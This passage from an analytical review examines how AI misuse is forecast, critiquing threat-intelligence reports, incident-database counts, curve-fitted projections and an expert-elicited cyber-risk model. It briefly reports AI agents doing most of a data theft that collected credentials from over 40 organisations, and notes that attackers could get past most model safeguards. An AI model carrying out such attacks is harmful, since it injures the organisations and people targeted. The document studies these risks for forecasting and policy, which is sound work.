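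By 2026 there was much more evidence of adoption. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says that it has for the first time seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes AI helped to develop. Google may have stopped the exploit before the attacker could use it widely. Anthropic reports that the approach it found in the 2025 espionage campaign has since spread to every type of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available attack frameworks now automate much of what the group behind that campaign had to build for itself. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said that open-source tools of this kind would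 increase the risk considerably.

These reports come from companies that sell AI or security services, and they describe selected cases. Anthropic says its cases are not typical misuse. CSIS quotes the security company CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries from 2024 to 2025. It adds that most of these attacks used existing methods. The figure could also rise because analysts identified more groups as AI users, even if those groups attacked no more often.

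CSIS considers autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational" and thinks AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. It cites a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which one capable operator used AI extensively but directed every stage. Anthropic's September report weakens the claim about autonomy. In one data theft, AI agents did nearly all the work and collected access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. CSIS's view that AI mainly helps with familiar attacks holds up better, because people still chose the targets in the operations Anthropic describes, and the thieves sought the same kinds of data as before.

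The 2026 evidence therefore undermines Lukošiūtė and Swanda's premise that adoption is low, at least for cyberattacks, but their criticism of test scores still stands. Mythos-class models score far higher than older Claude models on cyber tests, yet nearly all the misuse Anthropic reported involved the older models. A forecaster who ranked models by test score would have expected more misuse of the Mythos-class models, because test scores don't account for access and safeguards, which mattered more.

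Forecasts still have to treat adoption as a quantity that changes. A forecast that fixed it at the level suggested by the 2023 phishing counts would probably have predicted too few AI-assisted attacks for 2026. The size of the error is unknown, because none of these sources reports both the number of attackers who use AI and the number who don't.

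## Forecasts from counts of recorded incidents

AI companies can count only the misuse they catch on their own services. Public incident databases cover any AI system whose failures or misuse reach the news, and their records go back years, so forecasters can fit curves to the counts. An *incident* is a recorded event, whether accident or misuse, in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm.

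### How the two main databases count

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. It accepts reports of near misses as well as actual harm to people, property or the environment (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Anyone can submit a report. Human editors check whether AI was involved closely enough to qualify and group all reports about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports.

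Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, relies on this database because its records are stable. But manual review is slow, and coverage is skewed towards English-language media and prominent events. The yearly count of incidents stayed below 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Editors keep adding older events, so past totals can change.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead runs an automated monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and tags the events that involve AI. About 1,000 such events a day go to a small language model, which filters out irrelevant ones. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could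 have. The models also classify each article separately, and if most articles about an event get a different label from the event itself, the event's label changes. Finally, another model merges events that look alike.

The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event. It is likely to record later articles as a separate event, so it could count a story twice if the story returns to the news when a trial begins. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 to replace older machine-learning techniques, and it has been reclassifying the earlier events to make the series consistent.

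A more basic question, which Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved, is whether a failure that recurs or affects many people counts as one incident or many. The OECD monitor has a single entry for the 832 accounts Anthropic banned, and the AI Incident Database also has single entries that cover many cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched that database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 2 incidents in 2024, each about one person, and 12 in 2025, which it estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three were safety tests, and three summarised problems affecting many users. The number of incidents rose sixfold and the estimated number of instances at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure is a sensible estimate of how fast the problem grew.

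### A forecast of 6 to 11 times as many incidents

In January 2026, a team from a hackathon held by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, published a forecast based on the AI Incident Database. The team expects the yearly number of recorded incidents to rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030.

It fitted a Poisson regression to yearly totals from the 1990s to 2025. Because the count had started to rise much faster around 2021, the team let the growth rate change there. The usual formula for such a break is

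log λ(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − 2021)

where λ(t) is the expected number of incidents in year t. The growth rate is b before 2021 and b + c afterwards. The team gave recent years extra weight, and it scaled up the incomplete count for 2025 using the share of incidents that normally arrives by a given month. For example, if 70% usually arrive by the end of September, 210 incidents at that point become an estimate of 300 for the year.

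A logistic regression then divides each year's total among seven types of risk. The shares always add up to 100%, which avoids the contradictions that separate curves can produce. The team expects malicious use, misinformation and failures of system safety to grow fastest. It had set the model to give more weight to types whose share had recently surged, so the ranking partly reflects that choice.

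The team got its range by running the model many times with slightly different assumptions and keeping the middle 90% of the results. As a 90% range, 6- to 11-fold is surprisingly narrow for a five-year forecast, at only about 1.35-fold each way. Random scatter in the counts adds almost nothing to the width, because a Poisson count with a mean of 3,000 falls within 3% of that mean nine times out of ten. Nearly all of the width comes from the range of growth rates the team allowed.

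Under the random-walk formula given earlier, a range this narrow implies that yearly growth deviates from the trend by only about 6%, if the trend was estimated from five yearly changes. The acceleration around 2021 was a much larger deviation. The model can fit it only by including a break, and it assumes there won't be another before 2030.

The team backtested its method on 2022 to 2024, forecasting up to three years ahead, and compared the results with a baseline that extended the recent average. The model did not beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when the count surged. A growth model can easily beat a flat average when the series is growing, so continuing the recent growth rate would have been a fairer baseline. The team also seems to have chosen the 2021 break after seeing the surge that followed, which a forecaster in 2021 could not have done. It then used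 the backtest errors to set the width of its ranges, so the same years can't be used to check whether those ranges are reliable.

Growth of 6- to 11-fold over five years means 43% to 62% a year. The count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, which is within that range, but the team's data already included part of 2025. Extending the earlier growth rate, a much simpler method, would have done as well. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, puts growth at 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and five more years at that rate give a 7.6-fold rise. The first real test will be the total for 2026. Starting from 362 incidents in 2025, the forecast implies about 520 to 585 in 2026 and about 2,200 to 4,000 in 2030.

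Editors would then have to process 6 to 11 new incidents a day, compared with one a day in 2025. The team notes that a single person compiled half of the reports. If the editors can't keep up, the count will level off regardless of how much harm occurs. The team says it is forecasting recorded incidents. It also says real growth would probably slow once people had fully adopted AI, but its model leaves out this slowdown.

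### Three scenarios for the OECD monitor

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses the OECD's monthly counts of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024 to estimate how many reports AI regulators may have to handle. The counts rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to over 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024.

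Their method is exponential smoothing, which in its simplest form updates an estimate of the current level each month:

new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3 and the old level is 500, a month with 844 events raises the level to about 603. Other versions smooth the trend in the same way as the level, and the forecaster extends both into the future.

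Cebrian and colleagues present three scenarios, without probabilities. In the worst, AI spreads unchecked and the count of recorded incidents passes 2,500 a month by 2030. In the middle one, regulation slows growth and the count reaches about 1,000. In the best, strong oversight makes it fall after 2025, possibly to below current levels. Exponential smoothing uses only past counts, so the forecasts could reflect regulation only through the settings they chose for each scenario. Their example of a successful intervention is a ChatGPT update in June 2023, after which the number of jailbreak prompts (instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards) fell. That is some evidence that a company can reduce one kind of misuse of its own product, but it has little bearing on whether laws will reduce the worldwide total.

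They also project each kind of problem separately, and these projections can contradict the projected total. Incidents involving robustness and digital security could exceed 1,000 a month by 2030, which is as many as the middle scenario includes for all kinds combined.

These scenarios imply far slower growth than the hackathon forecast. Reaching 1,000 a month by 2030 from the peak of 844 takes about 3% growth a year, and reaching the worst case of 2,500 takes about 20%. Starting from a peak makes growth look slow, but even from the 500 a month of late 2023, the worst case takes only about 28% a year, compared with 43% for the hackathon team's lowest figure.

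| | Hackathon team | Cebrian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | AI Incident Database, yearly, to 2025 | OECD monitor, monthly, to October 2024 |
| Forecast for 2030 | 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year | A decline, about 1,000 a month, or over 2,500 a month |
| Counts since | 362 in 2025, up 55% | 435 in January 2026, without hazards |
| Result so far | On course, but barely tested | Impossible to score on the revised data |

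Stanford HAI puts the OECD count at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The count has been rising sharply, and 435 is the highest month in a series that starts in 2020, so the revised figure for early 2024 must be lower. Comparing 435 with the earlier figure of 844 would therefore wrongly suggest that the count has halved since early 2024 and that the best scenario is coming true. Stanford HAI leaves out hazards and the OECD has changed its method, and both probably contribute to the gap.

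The OECD gives two figures for its current output, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another. The first is about 300 a month, close to the new counts, and the second is about 900, close to the old peak. The higher figure may be left over from the old method. Anyone who wants to score the three scenarios would first have to refit them to the revised series, with hazards included.

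### Correcting for delay, exposure and media attention

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to estimate risk from incident records using methods from disease surveillance, where case counts are also late and incomplete. They apply three corrections to data from the AI Incident Database.

The first adjustment is for delay. The researchers scale up the counts for recent months, as the hackathon team did for 2025. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), the median delay since 2021 was one day, and 97.7% of incidents were recorded within four months. These figures exclude incidents that nobody has reported yet, so true delays are probably longer.

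The second correction adjusts for exposure, using either a simple rate or the regression term described earlier. The third adjusts for media attention. For deepfakes, they add the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" as a predictor. They don't make this correction for self-driving cars because they consider spikes in coverage too short to bias the series.

They then assign each month to one of six phases:

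- *No evidenced occurrence*: there are no records.
- *Rare occurrence*: incidents are sporadic.
- *Rapid expansion*: incidents grow faster than use.
- *Endemic and unmitigated*: the rate is stable and high.
- *Endemic and mitigated*: the rate is lower because safeguards are helping.
- *Rare and mitigated*: incidents are few and mild.

In practice, the assignment depends on how far the month's level is from the series average and on the slope over three months. Some of the rules overlap, so a harm rising from a low level meets the criteria for both rare occurrence and rapid expansion.

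The researchers forecast from the phases using a *transition matrix*, a table of the chances of staying in each phase or moving to another during one forecast period. In their hypothetical example, a rare harm has a 65% chance of staying rare, a 30% chance of moving to rapid expansion and a small chance of moving further. The chance of it staying rare throughout two periods is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. This is the multi-state model described earlier, with the Markov assumption and fixed time steps.

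### A test on self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues first tried their method on self-driving cars. These cause accidents rather than misuse, but they have a mandatory record, which AI misuse does not. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. The researchers could therefore compare this record with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 self-driving incidents from between 2014 and February 2025.

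The correlation between monthly incidents and monthly collisions was only 0.123 over the 85 months that the researchers compared, so one series explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. (The dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months.) Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting the series against each other by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

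The phases did no better. When Abraham and colleagues classified both series separately, they got the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The comparison is stricter than it needed to be. The database had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. They could never match, because California had collisions in every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched a third of the time, which is still poor. The two sources also cover different events. The 75 incidents include cases involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, cases outside California, and one involving a navigation app during a wildfire. Some of the disagreement comes from this difference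 in scope rather than from how journalists choose stories.

That explanation doesn't fit the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet its average in the AI Incident Database was slightly higher over the next six months than before, because the suspension itself attracted coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but a forecaster who relied on the database would have missed the large drop in collisions.

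From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the database recorded 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Over four years that would be a drop of 1.1, about two-thirds of the average rate. But the fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. Abraham and colleagues take the difference between the two trends as a sign that the incidents resulted from more driving rather than more danger. That is plausible, but the data are too sparse to establish it, and the incidents come from several states while the miles come only from California.

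The researchers conclude that experts have to interpret the counts. To show how, they read the incident reports and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history and had the official collision data in the same study, so this doesn't show that an independent panel would find the same turning points, or find them in time to be useful.

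### Deepfakes, with GitHub stars as exposure

The second case, which is closer to misuse, is an analysis by Abraham and colleagues of 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many people make deepfakes, so the researchers measured exposure by the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can give a program a star, much like a bookmark. The researchers halved each star's weight every 24 months, assuming that old tools fall out of use.

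Their regression is

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

where t is time. The "risk" signal is the logarithm of actual incidents divided by expected incidents. An algorithm then divides this signal into periods with different averages, adding a break only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. It found breaks in July 2020 and March 2022, and the signal stayed at a higher average level for the 43 months after the second one.

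| Period | Incidents a month | Signal, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 to February 2022 | 0.3 | −0.83 |
| March 2022 to September 2025 | 6.5 | +0.43 |
| Finer division: January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| Finer division: February to September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

Abraham and colleagues say that the March 2022 break coincided with the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub page to 28 May 2023, 14 months after the break, so the arrival of both tools can't have caused it, whenever FaceFusion was released. The explanation also fits badly with the method. The regression includes GitHub stars to remove the effect of new tools, so a new tool should show up in the signal only if incidents rise by more than its stars would suggest.

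The date of the break is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different half-lives for the weight of stars, the main break fell in September 2021 with the original 24 months, but in February 2022 with 6 or 12 months. With a lower penalty, the algorithm placed breaks in October 2021 and January 2023. Incidents clearly increased, from less than one a month to more than six, but the raw count surged in 2023, and the earlier date depends on the adjustments.

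The regression also includes a curved time trend, which absorbs much of the long-run growth before the algorithm looks for breaks. A signal of +0.43 therefore means more incidents than the regression predicts from the time trend, tools and searches. It doesn't measure the total danger from deepfakes. The correction for media attention is also uncertain. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches went with 88% more incidents, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.121).

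The two schemes for assigning phases label the 43 months differently. In the main analysis, Abraham and colleagues use a simplified three-phase scheme and call the period "endemic unmitigated". Their six-phase rules give "endemic mitigated", because the level is only moderately high and slopes slightly downwards. They prefer the first label, arguing that no intervention has been shown to reduce the risk over the long run. This argument is reasonable, but it comes from outside the data. The choice matters a good deal to a regulator because it affects whether safeguards appear to be working.

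The researchers' description of the change as irreversible is harder to defend. In the finer division, the signal for the last eight months is back near its long-run average, although incidents had reached 13.2 a month, the highest level in the series. The number of stars had grown so much that incidents per unit of exposure looked normal again. The researchers leave open whether risk fell or the number of stars grew faster than risk did. Even if the signal had stayed high for all 43 months, that would not rule out a return, because the upper 95% limit on the monthly chance of leaving the phase would be 6.7%, which corresponds to a 57% chance of leaving within a year.

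They also credit a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a large and statistically significant drop in risk. At the average rates in the table, the three months before the policy and the three months after it would each contain about one incident or fewer. That is too few to give good evidence about the policy, whatever statistical adjustment is used. Elsewhere in the study, they attribute the same low period to the COVID pandemic.

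Abraham and colleagues consider the deepfake result defensible because a jump appears under many settings. Their main conclusions about self-driving cars also held up when they changed the settings, but the phases they described did not match California's records. If the incident records are biased, a result can hold under many settings and still be wrong.

The researchers fitted three standard forecasting models to the number of deepfake incidents. For the next 12 months, the models predict 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. The 95% range of the lowest forecast (0 to 6) does not overlap with that of the highest (12 to 21). The models differ mainly in whether they treat the recent surge as a peak, a plateau or the start of further growth. The highest one-year forecast is about six times the lowest, while the top of the hackathon team's five-year range for all incidents is less than twice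 the bottom. The two series are different, but the comparison suggests that a range from a single model is much too narrow.

### Records or harm

A curve fitted to incident counts predicts how many incidents will be recorded. It would also predict the growth of harm if the reporting rate, the counting rules and the average severity of an incident all stayed the same, but each is likely to change by 2030. The counts also depend on editors' workload and on how editors group events. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes its results in terms of media coverage, sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking how attention shifts between them.

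News coverage of incidents can also lead to more reports, because it prompts editors and journalists to look for more cases. Early in 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later The Guardian ran an article that called the post a study and put "industrial scale" in the headline. Cebrian and colleagues found a related effect in their simulations of supervision. When supervisors prioritize reports from experts, ordinary users have less reason to report, and supervisors can miss the problems those users notice.

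Some forecasters only need to predict the number of recorded incidents. For example, a regulator deciding how many people to hire to process reports should forecast all reports, including those that exist only because the media took an interest. For this purpose, which Cebrian and colleagues had in mind, a rise in reporting matters as much as a rise in harm.

Forecasters can try to weight incidents by severity, but severity labels are sparse and sometimes unsuitable. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports 214 incidents with detailed harm labels. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues had to use ratings of national-security impact. These ratings put 96% of the incidents in the two lowest categories and none in the highest, even though some crashes were fatal.

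*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends using the counts only as a lower limit on harm. The analyst estimates the actual amount of harm from other sources, estimates exposure separately, and compares the two trends. If the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. For fraud, official loss statistics can supply some of the missing information, although they have reporting problems too.

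Incident records are better evidence of whether a type of misuse has occurred than of how often it occurs. One well-documented case is enough to show that it has occurred, even if the database is incomplete.

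## Linked risk models built from expert estimates

Forecasters can ask experts to estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chances, which ban records and incident counts don't show. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the study.

AI companies usually set limits on what a model can do in tests. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that these limits measure a source of risk, not the risk itself. They point to aviation, where the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Setting a comparable limit for AI misuse requires a way to estimate harm from test scores.

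### Nine attack scenarios

The researchers classified attacks by attacker, target and method, and picked nine combinations. In the simplest, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 redirects a company's invoice payment. Very small groups steal data or sell stolen logins. Groups of about ten professionals knock websites offline, or use ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) against small or large firms. State-level teams sabotage small or large electricity companies, and the best-resourced state hackers steal weapons designs.

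Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the number of scenarios with an uplift is weak evidence of the share of all cybercrime that AI makes worse.

Each scenario has the same formula:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

This is the volume model described earlier, except that it starts from the number of attackers instead of the number of AI users. The researchers first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. For ransomware against small firms, they assumed 10 groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a success rate of 6.4% and damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack. That makes 128 successful attacks and $102 million of harm a year. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000 per attack. Ransom adds $165,000 on average,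 because about 30% of victims pay an average of about $550,000.

As a check, the researchers calculated that each criminal group would take $2.1 million in ransom, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they believe carry out such attacks earned as much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million worldwide in 2024, so the baseline is not absurd. But the check covers only ransom, which is a fifth of the harm, and other combinations of attempts and success rate, such as 400 attempts at 3.2%, would pass it equally well.

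### The probability of success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Murray and colleagues took the steps from ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that Anthropic's researchers also used, and calculated

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of completing a step given that the previous one succeeded. An attacker who reaches the fifth step must have completed the first four, so experts don't have to consider every combination of earlier successes and failures.

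In the ransomware scenario, three of the steps have baseline success rates of 90%, 90% and 80%. About 65% of attempts would pass these three, so only about 10% of those can pass the remaining steps to give the overall success rate of 6.4%. AI matters most at these harder steps, because raising a step from 20% to 40% doubles the overall success rate, while raising one from 90% to 100% increases it by only 11%. To save the experts' time, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

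Sometimes an attacker can try two methods at the same step and needs only one to work. If the methods are independent and succeed with probabilities A and B, the step succeeds with probability A + B − AB. If A is 30% and B is 20%, that is 44%. The probability is lower if the same defence stops both methods.

Every step in the model either succeeds or fails completely. A real attacker may get in but leave traces that help the victim's staff catch him later. The model counts this as a success, just as if he had left no traces.

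### A network that starts from test scores

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities whose arrows point to it. Here the arrows start from two sets of hacking tests and lead to the step probabilities, the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. When a new AI model appears, the user enters its test results and the network recalculates the harm.

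The first test, Cybench, has about 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The second, BountyBench, uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Its tasks have no natural ranking, so the researchers had a language model rank them in four ways, combined the lists, and compared part of the result with an expert's ranking.

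The network takes as input the hardest task an AI model can solve and assumes that the model can also solve all easier tasks. In practice, models sometimes solve harder tasks and fail easier ones. The best BountyBench result available to the researchers in 2025 was five solved tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. They acknowledge that this conversion is imperfect.

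The tests also fit some factors badly. Neither measures the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing. The researchers made ransom payments in the model depend on Cybench scores because some Cybench puzzles involve encryption, but they doubt either test has much to do with how much victims pay.

### Nine people and five simulated experts

*Expert elicitation* is a structured way to obtain probabilities and ranges from experts. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI capability, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and reasons in an online workshop moderated by experienced forecasters, and each gave a second set of estimates on their own. This lets people learn from each other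 while limiting the pressure to agree.

Collecting expert estimates is also a lot of work. The ransomware scenario for small firms has ten uncertain factors and five capability levels per test, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. The nine experts therefore covered only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

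Experts who disagree with the rest of a panel should usually be less certain. The researchers tested this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with how far their estimates were from the group average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every capability level. These checks measure consistency and can't show who was right, because the whole panel could be wrong.

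### From estimates to a range of harm

The next step turned each set of answers into a distribution. For probabilities, the researchers used the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities, they used a version called PERT, whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks there are most likely 10 criminal groups, but there could be as few as 5 or as many as 45. The mean is 15, which is 1.5 times the best guess. If all four factors in the harm formula were equally lopsided, multiplying the best guesses would give a misleadingly low answer, about a fifth of the mean harm.

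A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that person's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. Drawing from one person at a time accounts for the possibility that someone who expects many attackers may also expect high success rates. But apart from the shared test scores, each expert's factors seem to be drawn independently. Since errors in the links tend to be positively correlated, the resulting ranges are likely to be too narrow.

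### Results at two levels of capability

The researchers compared the baseline with two cases. In the first, attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI of autumn 2025, represented by scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. In the second, which the researchers call saturation, AI can reliably solve all the tasks in both tests.

AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios at the 2025 level, and harm rose further at saturation. The exceptions at the 2025 level were ransomware against large firms and espionage by top state hackers, where expected harm fell below the baseline. According to the simulated experts, this was partly because current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. For espionage, small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large overall reduction. The drop is also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often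 gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off the high values lowers the mean. The same artefact probably reduced the estimated uplift in some of the other scenarios.

No single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. The researchers measured each factor's contribution on a log scale. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and raises the success rate by half, harm triples, and the extra attackers account for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the increase. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. According to the simulated experts, a greater risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit how many attempts each attacker made.

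Amateur invoice fraud had the largest uplift at the 2025 level. This result is also one of the least reliable, because neither test measures how well AI deceives people and no human panel estimated the scenario.

The table gives some of the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against small firms. The figures are the most likely values, with 90% ranges in brackets. The baseline total is a simple product of best guesses.

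| | Baseline | AI of autumn 2025 | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups (BountyBench) | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group (BountyBench) | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Recovery cost per attack (Cybench) | $0.65 million | $0.70 million (0.28–1.84) | $0.76 million (0.38–1.53) |
| Total harm a year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

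Murray and colleagues measure uplift by comparing means. Comparing the totals for the baseline and for 2025, which look almost identical, would not do this, because the baseline total is a product of best guesses and the 2025 total is the peak of a very lopsided distribution.

The range for 2025 spans a factor of about 200, or 14-fold each way, which is wider than the 5-fold range for the four independent links in the earlier example and narrower than the 27-fold range for perfectly correlated ones. The ranges for 2025 and saturation overlap almost completely, but the difference between them isn't necessarily noise. Someone who misjudges the number of ransomware groups will tend to err in the same direction at both levels, and much of that error cancels out in the ratio. The researchers call the results illustrative rather than a forecast, and they warn against basing decisions directly on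 the numbers because the use of simulated experts is still experimental. They think the results can still help to compare and rank risks.

### How simulated experts differed from people

In the ransomware scenario for small firms, both groups estimated the same factors. The simulated experts' probabilities for each step were, on average, within 6% of the human average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each 55% too low, the product is too low by a factor of 11. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

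Murray and colleagues give two different ranks, 13 and 16, for the BountyBench task that represents 2025 capability in the human estimates. If 16 is correct, the people were assessing a slightly stronger AI than the simulated experts were, which could explain part of the gap at the 2025 level.

The human estimates also became more uncertain as AI capability rose, which makes sense because nobody had yet observed how criminals would use a stronger model. The simulated experts' estimates did not become more uncertain in this way. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the people did, and they sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks.

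Using a language model instead of people to make the estimates can change the answer by a factor of ten, and eight of the nine scenarios rely on the language model alone. A human panel would probably have estimated larger uplifts in those scenarios too, though we have only one comparison to extrapolate from. That comparison doesn't show whether the people or the model came closer to the truth.

### A model without dates

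The network estimates how much yearly harm to expect if attackers have AI that can solve certain tasks. It contains no dates, so it can't predict when the harm will occur. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues mention a simpler formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm follows. A capability curve supplies the first of these probabilities.

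Suppose the curve gives a 40% chance that AI will have saturated both tests by a certain date. If yearly harm in some scenario is $100 million at the current level and $200 million at saturation, the expected harm is

0.6 × $100 million + 0.4 × $200 million = $140 million

The network can do this calculation directly because it accepts a distribution over test results as well as a single result. But it assumes that every attacker has full access to the AI and uses it. If harm without AI would be $80 million and only half of otherwise similar attackers use AI, the estimate falls to $110 million. A forecast for a particular date therefore also needs the release dates and adoption rates discussed earlier. Murray and colleagues left out a factor for how often attackers get past safeguards, because attackers could get past most of them at the time, but they suggest adding one.

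The date and the link need separate scores, because the overall forecast of $140 million can match the actual harm even when the link is wrong. If AI has saturated the tests, for example, the predicted harm was $200 million, so the link was too strong. The date can be scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 40% forecast of an event that happened scores 0.36, where 0 is perfect. To score the link, the forecaster has to wait until attackers have used the capability for some time and then compare the actual harm with the prediction for that capability level.

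### Has the saturated case arrived?

Cybench is more or less saturated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the best score at about 93% in July 2026 and rejects the test as an indicator because it can no longer separate strong models. 93% of the 42 tasks in SaferAI's ranking is about 39, just past the 38th-ranked task that SaferAI uses to represent saturation.

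BountyBench is less clear. Anterola and colleagues report a best result of at most 5 out of 47 tasks. This matches the 2025 result in SaferAI's study, so it is probably not a new measurement. A current model would very likely do better. No model released before 2026 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack even once, but two models had done so by mid-2026.

In the ransomware scenario, moving from the 2025 level to saturation raises estimated harm about 2.1-fold through the factors tied to BountyBench, but only about 12% through those tied to Cybench. These figures are a rough guide, since they come from multiplying the changes in the simulated experts' most likely values, and they leave out ransom payments. A nearly perfect Cybench score therefore changes the model's estimate of harm very little, and someone would have to run BountyBench on current models to find out whether the saturated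 case has arrived.

### Comparison with official losses

The FBI recorded cybercrime losses of $16.6 billion for 2024 and $20.9 billion for 2025, an increase of 26%. The direction of this change agrees with the model, but losses had already grown by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2024, so growth did not speed up in 2025.

This is not evidence against the model either, because the AI that Murray and colleagues treat as the 2025 level appeared late in that year and can have affected only a small part of the year's losses. The FBI's figure for 2026, due in 2027, will be the first to cover a year in which AI came close to solving Cybench.

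Even that figure will be a poor test. If harm in the ransomware scenario doubled, the extra $100 million or so would be only half a percent of the FBI's 2025 total. A change in losses from investment scams, which none of the nine scenarios covers, or in the reporting rate could easily hide an increase that small. The model also leaves out new defences, so in principle it could be right about attackers and still predict too much harm.

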